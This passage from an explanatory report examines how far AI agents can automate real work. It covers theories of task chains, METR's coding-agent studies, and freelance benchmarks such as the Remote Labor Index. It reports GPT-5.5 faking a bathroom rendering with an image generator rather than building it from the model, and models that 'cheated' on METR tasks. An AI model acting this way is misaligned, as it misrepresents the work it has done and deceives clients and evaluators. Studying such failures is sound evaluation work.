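Over a longer period, Demirer and colleagues also let the firm redraw its jobs, and they treat this change as free too. They assume that a worker's wage is proportional to all the skill the job requires, and that work takes extra time whenever it passes from one worker to the next. The cost of a job is then:

cost of a job = (total skill required) × (total working time + time to hand the work on)

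Dividing work into narrower jobs makes better use of skilled workers but adds time spent on hand-offs. For example, a professor wipes the board at a professor's wage because finding someone cheaper in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

AI can change which division of work is cheaper. An earlier draft gives the example of one step that needs 2 units of skill and 4 hours, followed by another that needs 4 units and 2 hours, with the first worker spending 5 hours on the handover if the steps are split. One worker doing both would cost 6 × 6 = 36, while two specialists would cost 2 × 9 + 4 × 2 = 26. If AI brings each step down to 2 units of skill and 2 hours, one worker costs 4 × 4 = 16 and two cost 18, so the firm should merge the jobs. If it keeps both workers, its cost still falls from 26 to 18, so in this case slow reorganisation delays only a small part of the benefit.

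The theory does not predict whether jobs will generally become broader or narrower, because AI can also make hand-offs easier. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) assumes that the wage depends on the most expert task in a job, not on the sum of its skills. In its model, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and can broaden it when running the machine requires knowledge that the jobholder already has. The same AI could therefore split jobs at a company with well-documented systems and broaden them at one that depends on its clerks' memories.

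### O-ring production

A related theory leads to similar conclusions without relying on the order of steps. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that in many kinds of production the qualities of the parts multiply, so one bad part can ruin the whole product. He named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The Scaffold's *the work that remains* points out that the shuttle was destroyed even though nearly all its other parts had worked.

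Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the others and do them better. In a made-up example, a worker has six hours for three tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Spending two hours on each gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A machine that does one task at quality 1, half as well as the worker did, still raises output to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Giving the machine a second task would lower output to 1 × 1 × 6 = 6. So the value of automating a task depends on which other tasks the firm has already automated.

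Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when machines improve smoothly. They also find that partial automation can raise workers' income because the remaining tasks become more valuable. If so, forecasts that average the exposure of a job's tasks to AI would overstate how many workers AI displaces.

In both theories, a firm can have many tasks that AI does well and still automate few of them, but the causes differ. In Gans and Goldfarb's theory, tasks affect one another through the worker's time, and reordering them would change nothing. The chain theory links tasks through the shared check, and reordering the steps can change whether a person or AI does them. Evidence that AI use depends on the order of steps would therefore favour the chain theory, while evidence merely that tasks depend on one another would fit both.

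### Data for the tests

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people already did with AI, and the order of the steps. They started from O*NET, a database of roughly 18,000 tasks in 872 US occupations. To identify tasks AI could do, they used ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, in which people judged whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. Under these ratings, 44 per cent of the tasks count as exposed to AI. To identify tasks people already did with AI, they used Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks. About 13 per cent of the tasks had enough usable conversations to count as done with AI.

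O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in sequence. This is a weak point because the model might place tasks side by side just because they are about the same subject. People probably use AI for similar tasks anyway, so this grouping would produce runs of AI steps even if workers don't do those tasks in that order.

They checked the method against sequences ordered by people rather than by a language model. The American Productivity & Quality Center, a membership organisation, publishes a catalogue of business processes in which working groups of practitioners list the steps in order. The steps for buying materials, for example, include, in order, reviewing requests, approving them, collecting quotes, issuing purchase orders and resolving exceptions. They gave GPT-5-mini the steps of 345 of these processes in shuffled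 order. It ordered 70 per cent of neighbouring pairs correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and reproduced the full sequence in 24 per cent of cases.

Demirer and colleagues also tested the model on records of 215,715 real cases from organisations including a police force, a hospital and a university. It ordered 79 per cent of all pairs correctly. The figure was 96 per cent for traffic fines but only 49 per cent for domestic travel claims, where the model put "Request Payment" first. It treated this step as the employee's request, but the finance system makes the request near the end of the process. These results make it unlikely that the O*NET sequences only group tasks by topic. The sequences still contain many errors, and nobody knows the true order for the occupations themselves.

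Demirer and colleagues also used the business processes as a second sample for two of the three tests. The processes had no data on AI use, so they labelled the 13,482 steps by matching each one to the most similar O*NET task. Only 15 per cent of the steps had a close enough match. They counted the rest as neither exposed to AI nor done with it, which left 4 per cent of the steps as AI steps.

### What the tests found

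| Prediction | O*NET occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orders |
| A step is likelier to go to AI if its neighbour does | 11 percentage points likelier; 5 to 6 within occupation families | Too few cases to test |
| Scattered AI-able steps mean less AI use | No detectable effect | Less AI use, but the size of the effect is unstable |

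The runs are longer than chance would produce, but still short. The average run in the O*NET data is 1.45 steps, so most AI steps there have few or no AI neighbours. In the business processes, the average run exceeds chance by 0.07 steps. Luck can't explain the difference, but it is far too small to change how a firm works. Demirer and colleagues point out that long runs are unlikely when so few steps count as AI steps. They also repeated the O*NET test on twelve samples limited to tasks that workers perform often. The average run was longer than in random orders in eleven samples, but clearly outside the range of chance in only four.

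The neighbour test has the strongest results. It compares similar tasks in different occupations, such as analysing data, which astronomers do with AI in these records and survey interviewers do without it. A task is about 11 percentage points more likely to be an AI task if the one just before or after it is, a large difference given that only 13 per cent of all tasks are AI tasks. Some of the difference arises because certain occupations use more AI throughout, and it falls to 5 or 6 points in comparisons within the same family of occupations. In those same comparisons, tasks two places away have no detectable effect, whereas they should matter about as much as immediate neighbours if heavy AI use throughout an occupation explained the rest.

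This still does not show that anyone ran an AI chain. The Claude data record conversations about individual tasks, so two neighbouring tasks can both appear because different people used Claude for each. Neighbouring tasks may also suit AI for the same reason, as drafting and editing do. When Demirer and colleagues looked only at tasks classed as automated in the Claude data, the neighbour effect shrank to 1 or 2 points within occupation families and was often indistinguishable from zero. Even this definition of automation is looser than the theory's. For example, charging the cost of orders to the right accounts counts as automated because users in most of the matching conversations told Claude to do the job rather than working on it with Claude, but it is unknown whether they then checked the figures.

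Another problem is that the data come from only one provider, so a task counts as manual if people do it only with ChatGPT. A task also counts as manual if Anthropic withheld all the matching conversations, which happened for about a third of the tasks it had matched. Demirer and colleagues argue that such gaps mostly hide real AI use and so make their tests conservative. That is true if the gaps fall at random. But if people choose Claude for programming and something else for correspondence, neighbouring tasks would be in the data or missing from it together, which alone would create runs.

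The test of fragmentation bears most directly on the idea that order matters, and its results have changed between drafts. It uses a simpler index than the theory does. The index assumes that AI does every exposed step and that neighbouring AI steps merge into one piece of work, then divides the number of remaining pieces by the original number of steps. If two neighbouring steps out of five are exposed, four pieces remain and the index is 4/5. In an earlier draft, Demirer and colleagues reported that a 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of an occupation's tasks done with AI. In the October 2026 version, they found no detectable effect in the O*NET data.

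A change in the controls probably explains the difference. The index falls when exposed steps cluster, but also when there are more of them. The draft calculated the index from all exposed tasks but controlled only for the 14 per cent that a language model could speed up without extra software. An occupation with many of the other exposed tasks would have had a low index and heavy AI use whatever their order. The later version uses the same set of tasks for the index and the control, and the arrangement of tasks then has no measurable additional effect on AI use.

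The business processes show the predicted effect, but its size depends on how similar two descriptions must be before a label carries over. Demirer and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With a cut-off of 0.69, processes one standard deviation more fragmented had an AI share 0.63 standard deviations lower. With a cut-off of 0.72, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations. More fragmented processes had a lower AI share at all eleven cut-offs tested, which is some reassurance about the direction of the effect. But the labels come from O*NET tasks, so the result does not describe AI use in any company's actual process. A direct test would need records like those of the police force and the hospital that also showed which steps AI had done and where someone had checked its work.

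## Software: code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software development comes closest to having such records. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which records each change and its author. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, a contributor proposes a change in a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and merges it into the code or rejects it. Researchers can often see what an agent wrote, whether a person accepted it and whether anyone had to repair it later. Agents have also gone further in software than in any other business function, largely because of how the work is structured.

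### Why software suits agents

Code is text, so an agent can write, run and change it from a command line without using a graphical interface. Many projects have automatic tests, which run the code and compare its output with the right answer. An agent can run them after every change and fix what fails. This gives a high value of c, the share of errors caught and repaired in the arithmetic of many steps, with almost no extra work. If a bad change gets through, version control can restore the earlier code, although it can't recover a payment that the faulty program has already sent. The repository also contains much of the context, in the code, documentation and history of changes.

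Tests also help train the models that agents run on. AI companies train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which is easiest when a program can check the result. A researcher at the nonprofit METR notes that any automatically graded task can be used for training. Models are therefore good at coding partly because code is easy to check, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the model and how much from the kind of work.

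For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to internal models and information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that agents did significant engineering work there. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding a program, finding security flaws or making code faster. They were much weaker at problems that required strategic judgement.

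One of the tests behind that finding, MirrorCode, resembles a code migration, in which a company moves an old program to a new language or system. The agent has to recreate a complex program in a different language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete versions of this task that would take people weeks. The work is long but well structured, because the original program defines what the copy should do. A company would also have to move its data and users to the new program, which MirrorCode doesn't test.

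Public figures on how much code agents write cover only part of the total. In February 2026, METR cited an estimate that Claude Code alone wrote about 4 per cent of the commits (saved changes) on GitHub. That leaves out every other agent, and any AI-written code that developers saved under their own names. By September, agents wrote "a large share" of the pull requests that popular open-source projects merged, according to Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*

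### What maintainers accept

The best-known test of coding agents is SWE-bench, which uses problems that people reported in real open-source projects and that developers later fixed. The agent receives the code from before the fix and has to solve the problem. An automatic grader then runs tests that came with the developer's solution. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems, from twelve projects, that people screened to remove unclear tasks and unfair tests. By August 2025, the best models were solving 70 to 75 per cent of them.

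In March 2026, METR examined whether maintainers would accept solutions that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. Five models had written the changes, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

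Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether good work sometimes failed the tests, and found that it did on only one of 27 problems. For its main results, METR therefore assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so a rejection does not prove that a change is bad. To allow for this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged years before or more recently. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR then divided the acceptance rate for each model by 0.68:

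corrected acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's solutions, its corrected rate would be 50 per cent, because they accept 68 per cent of human-written ones. If they also accepted 68 per cent of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, the corrected rate would equal the automatic score.

On average, the corrected rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, and the raw rate was 34.9 points below it. Those two gaps imply the following averages.

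| Measure | Average over the five models |
|---|---|
| Passed the automatic tests | About 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers, raw | About 23% |
| Accepted by maintainers, corrected | About 33% |

METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even after correcting for how often maintainers accept human work. The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the gap between passing tests and being accepted at about 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end of the range.

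### Why they rejected the rest

The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking a different part of the program, and some for not properly solving the reported problem even though they passed its tests. The last two faults show that the tests missed errors in what the code did, as well as poor style, which might be a matter of taste.

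Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code that passed the tests changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many solutions that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

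The evidence that the gap exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is widening. The automatic score rose faster than the corrected acceptance rate by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. If so, part of the gap exists because the agents had to meet standards that the problem description did not state.

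Other parts of the set-up could have shifted the result in either direction. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks that normally accompany a review, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. All five models are now more than a year old, so the 24-point figure applies to an earlier generation of agents.

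### Eighteen earlier tasks

METR's *Research Update* had found a more extreme result in August 2025. METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 problems from two large open-source projects. One problem was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The agent's solutions passed the developers' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but when METR staff reviewed 15 of them by hand, none was ready to merge.

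Only four of those 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults and one did not work properly. The first three faults were about as common in the solutions that failed. Passing the tests therefore gave little indication of whether the rest of the job was done, although four cases are too few to be sure.

Missing context probably wasn't the cause, because developers on both projects discuss their work in public and METR judged every problem solvable without private information. But these are mature projects with hundreds of contributors and very strict standards, and an internal tool with three users may not need the same documentation.

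METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that passed the tests, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do the average task from scratch. These estimates are rough and did not come from the developers who would have had to make the repairs. None of the agent's work could be merged unchecked, so it failed to automate the tasks, but the estimates suggest that a developer who started from its work might have saved time.

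The two studies are not directly comparable. In the earlier one, METR's own staff judged the solutions, and the human-written versions of the changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample.

### The time horizon

Both studies hold the kind of work fairly constant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to compare agents on work of different lengths. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though it may finish in minutes.

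Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, ranging from a question that takes seconds to projects that take many hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and had models attempt them. For each model, they then fitted a curve that is equivalent to:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. In 2025 models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which makes β about 0.86. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, a model would succeed about 12 per cent of the time.

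Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes in March 2025. By April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had one of about 17.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data. At 80 per cent reliability, its horizon was only 3.1 hours. A company that can't check every result would need even higher reliability, so it would have to assign shorter tasks.

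### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than most work, so they scored each task on 16 "messiness" factors, with one point for each factor present. Most of the factors match properties of the invoice dispute.

| Property of the work | Messiness factors |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Unclear scoring rules; unstated requirements for a useful result |
| Checkability | No ready means of checking an answer; scoring not fully automatic; effects that are hard to trace to a cause |
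| Context | Information to seek out; a novel situation |
| Cost of error | Irreversible mistakes; a state that is hard to reset; a limited resource |
| Dependence on others | Real-time coordination; a changing environment; opponents who exploit mistakes |
| Other | Real-life origin; a need for the agent to modify itself; a need for it to improve itself |

Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length did not. The average messiness score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Taken literally, the estimate implies that the success rate on a task scoring 8 would be about 39 percentage points lower than on a task of the same length with an average score.

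However, models improved just as fast on the messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half. This supports the view that messiness delays agents' success on a task but doesn't prevent it.

Both results are open to doubt. Kwa and colleagues picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which could have exaggerated the effect. A program could score every task, so the study provides little evidence about work whose quality only a person can judge. Mess also doesn't always hurt agents more than people. When the researchers gave the files in one search task meaningless names, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original instructions had named a report, and o1 often searched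 for that exact name, failed to find it and guessed.

The effect of context was clearer in a small test on METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers to resolve the same issues, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. It took maintainers less than five minutes, but a contractor needed more than an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 attempts. The models were proficient with the programming tools but struggled with how the parts of this codebase fitted together.

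### What the horizon leaves out

METR has since warned against reading too much into the measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an agent's horizon to the work of a new hire or freelancer with little background, not an experienced employee's. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job, because most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score.

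On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent success rate therefore doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task. Retrying would help only on the tasks with mixed results, whereas the chain theory treats it as a remedy for any failure.

The METR researcher who wrote about training material listed further limits. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. On a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because when an agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

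### Whether developers get faster

If AI-written code needs repair, developers might lose as much time as they save. METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR (2026) randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The ten who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both ranges include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on time.

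The true time saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason, including one who avoided any job that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusals more likely. Developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably say how long each task had taken. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become.

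To avoid these problems, METR gave everyone the same task and varied only the model in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot, and the task was ideal for an agent because timing the script measures the result.

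Starting to use a coding agent raised the number of changes developers got merged far more than switching to a better model did. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 until 1 July, and most of the developers who had been using it in Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated this as a natural experiment. Merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper. Five other model upgrades in 2026 brought no reliable increase either.

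If the models were holding developers back, a better one should have increased merged work. Hua's results suggest that the limit was something else, and an obvious candidate is the time people need to decide on and review changes. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and counting merges would miss a gain if developers used the better model for harder problems. The evidence is also observational, so it can't settle the question.

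### What a near-perfect score would leave out

Many coding benchmarks are now too easy for the best agents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 METR's tasks could barely distinguish the best models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. METR's (2026) estimates of the task length GPT-5.6 Sol can handle also ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

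*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly on work that a program can check. But when the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of their designs useful.

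Even a perfect score on SWE-bench would show only that the changes passed their tests when they were run. Barnett followed 6,774 changes by five coding agents after maintainers had accepted and merged them, and compared them with 5,044 merged human changes from the same projects and period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10 per cent of human changes needed one, about 15 per cent of the agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the original change also supplied about 70 per cent of the fixes, which spared people much of the repair work. The comparison doesn't show whether agents write worse code or take on different work.

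Benchmarks also leave out the time maintainers spend reviewing unwanted changes. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined changes that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. Their number rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, often without giving a reason. Some of the stated reasons were concrete, such as code that would not build, but others amounted to a feeling that the change looked AI-written, so the labels may include some good work. Only 14 per cent of the contributors had disclosed that they used AI. An agent can produce such a change in minutes with almost no effort from the submitter, but a maintainer still has to read enough of it to decide whether to accept it.

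## Freelance and professional projects: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents

Most paid work has no tests that a program can run, so a client who commissions a floor plan or a legal memo has to judge whether the result is good enough. GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index measure how well agents do such work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the three benchmarks for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In February 2026, the top scores were about 74 per cent on GDPval, 30 per cent on APEX-Agents and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, so agents appeared able to do most professional work or almost none of it, depending on the test.

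### Three tests of paid work

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240, mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia |
| Origin | Experts wrote them for the test | Experts wrote them for the test and made them hard for models | Freelancers' past projects |
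| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts, who compare the result with a professional's | A language model with a checklist | Trained evaluators, who compare the result with a professional's |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In one GDPval task, the agent does the work of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, preparing a quote from a price list and from international standards that it must find online. In an APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate the present value of the payouts a company would make to shareholders if it became a property trust. The company's documents are mixed in with files about unrelated firms. One Remote Labor Index project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five product animations, based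 on photographs. The freelancer who did the project reported spending 60 hours on it.

Working time alone doesn't determine how hard a task is for an agent. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, and they take people less than a third as long as GDPval's, but the top score was less than half as high. One likely reason is that the APEX-Agents files include duplicates and half-finished projects, so the agent has to work out which ones matter, whereas GDPval provides only the relevant files. Other differences may also contribute. Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train AI, used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and the agents have no web access. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold lowered the scores by giving the models 79 tools to manage, and that a plain coding agent would probably have done better.

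The scores also measure different things. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent on GDPval includes the 60 per cent of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work and the 14 per cent they called a tie. APEX-Agents checks whether the answer contains particular facts, and an expert could easily prefer a well-presented document that gets one of them wrong. Some GDPval tasks have also become easier over time, because about 5 per cent are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent can now look up what happened.

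By February, GDPval was nearly unable to distinguish the best models from one another, and several generations of models have been released since. The Remote Labor Index had the most room for scores to improve, and its developers have kept testing new models on it.

### What a reasonable client would accept

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built their test, the *Remote Labor Index*, from projects that freelancers had already completed. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each past project. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects, including a few dozen from other sources. Each consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average cost was about $600, for a total of about $144,000.

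The selection of projects affects the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that their web-based viewer could not easily display, such as server-side web programming, which agents do well. They also left out projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management, where agents would probably struggle. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

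Three evaluators read each project's brief, compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

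Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but when nearly all the work fails, evaluators often agree by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 per cent of the work at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers audited every result marked as a success, which guards against scores that are too high, but the agreement rate gives little indication of how consistently people would judge borderline work.

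The standard may also be stricter than many clients are. Someone who needs a poster might accept one slightly worse than a professional's at a tenth of the price, but the evaluators' scale has no grade for work that is worse but still good enough. Professionals also score 100 per cent by definition, because their work sets the standard. In METR's study of code, maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human-written changes they reviewed. If clients also reject some of the work they get from freelancers, the gap between agents and freelancers is smaller than the automation rate suggests.

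### From 2.5 to 21 per cent

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Those six had cost clients $1,720, about 1.2 per cent of the total. Mazeika and colleagues checked roughly 400 evaluations for failures. About 46 per cent of the results were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete and 18 per cent included corrupt or unusable files. The failures included an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes, and a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. The successes included sound effects for a retro game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

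By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 15.8 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both the models and the test conditions had changed. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in the first round had an hour per project and little of the software that the work required. In the new round, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when the task called for one, a powerful graphics processor. They could also operate programs by looking at the screen and clicking.

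The Center also added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would. It did this because an agent that has just finished a job tends to overrate the result. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares what it finds with the brief. The worker then revises, and the cycle repeats until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. In the calculation for tasks with many steps, the critic raises c, the share of errors that someone catches and repairs. The Center found that the critic improved results but gives no figure for the improvement.

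Better conditions therefore explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it. Scale AI and the Center had already extended the time limit and installed more software by early 2026, when the top score was still about 4 per cent. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools and the same kind of critic.

The Center capped spending at $50 per project for most models and at $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run, so that few runs would stop for lack of money. These caps allow a rough estimate of whether a client would save money by trying an agent first on every project and hiring a freelancer when it fails. With Fable 5, the client avoids the average fee of $600 on 15.8 per cent of projects, which saves about $95 per attempt before counting the agent's cost of up to $150. With Opus 4.8, the saving is about $50, the same as the cap. Most runs presumably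 cost less than the cap, and the successes may not have been projects of average price, so the calculation can't show whether the client comes out ahead, but it suggests that a score of 16 per cent was close to the point where trying an agent first begins to save money.

Evaluators in the original study took 11.4 minutes on average to check a result, so a client who accepted one result in six would spend a little over an hour on reviews for each success, compared with the 11.5 hours that the median project took a freelancer. Clients may need longer than the evaluators did, because they would have only the brief to check against rather than a finished professional version.

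Early press reports put Fable 5's score at 16.1 per cent. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that the Center had finished only 218 of the 240 projects when US export controls cut off access to the model in June. That score equals 35 successes, and it would have fallen to 14.6 per cent if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The current score of 15.8 per cent equals 38 successes out of 240, so the Center seems to have run the missing projects once access returned and found three more successes.

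Newer models have since passed it. The leaderboard at Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92. The first two are one project apart. With a sample of 240 projects, a score of 21 per cent is consistent with a true rate of roughly 16 to 27 per cent, so the order of the three is weak evidence of which model is better. The rise since October 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

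### The bathroom that was only a picture

In one architecture project, the client supplied twelve files, including a scanned official floor plan, photographs of the site and measurements. The project required a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would normally build a 3D model of the bathroom from the measurements and use software to produce the images from it, so that they show a room that fits the space.

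GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom and a 3D model, but the model was a crude, misshapen block with no surface materials. GPT-5.5 had faked the picture with an image generator instead of producing it from the model. A client who looked only at the picture might well have accepted the work. Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan of the three agents and a more detailed model, but the Center judged that its work would not have been accepted either. In another project, Fable 5's engagement ring also looked convincing at first, but a closer look at the prongs holding the stone revealed flaws.

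Such faults are hard to catch automatically. The Center built a judge, an agent that opens both versions in the right software and decides whether a client would accept the newer one. The Center adjusted the judge so that its acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3 per cent, then applied it to two models it had never assessed.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
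|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the success of the new ones by a factor of two to three. The Center attributes this to the judge needing the same skills as the worker. To discover the fake bathroom, it has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. The critic may have made the problem worse, because if a worker revises until an AI critic finds no more faults, the remaining faults are ones that AI critics miss, and an AI judge is likely to miss them too. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval has a milder form of the problem, agreeing with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agree with one another.

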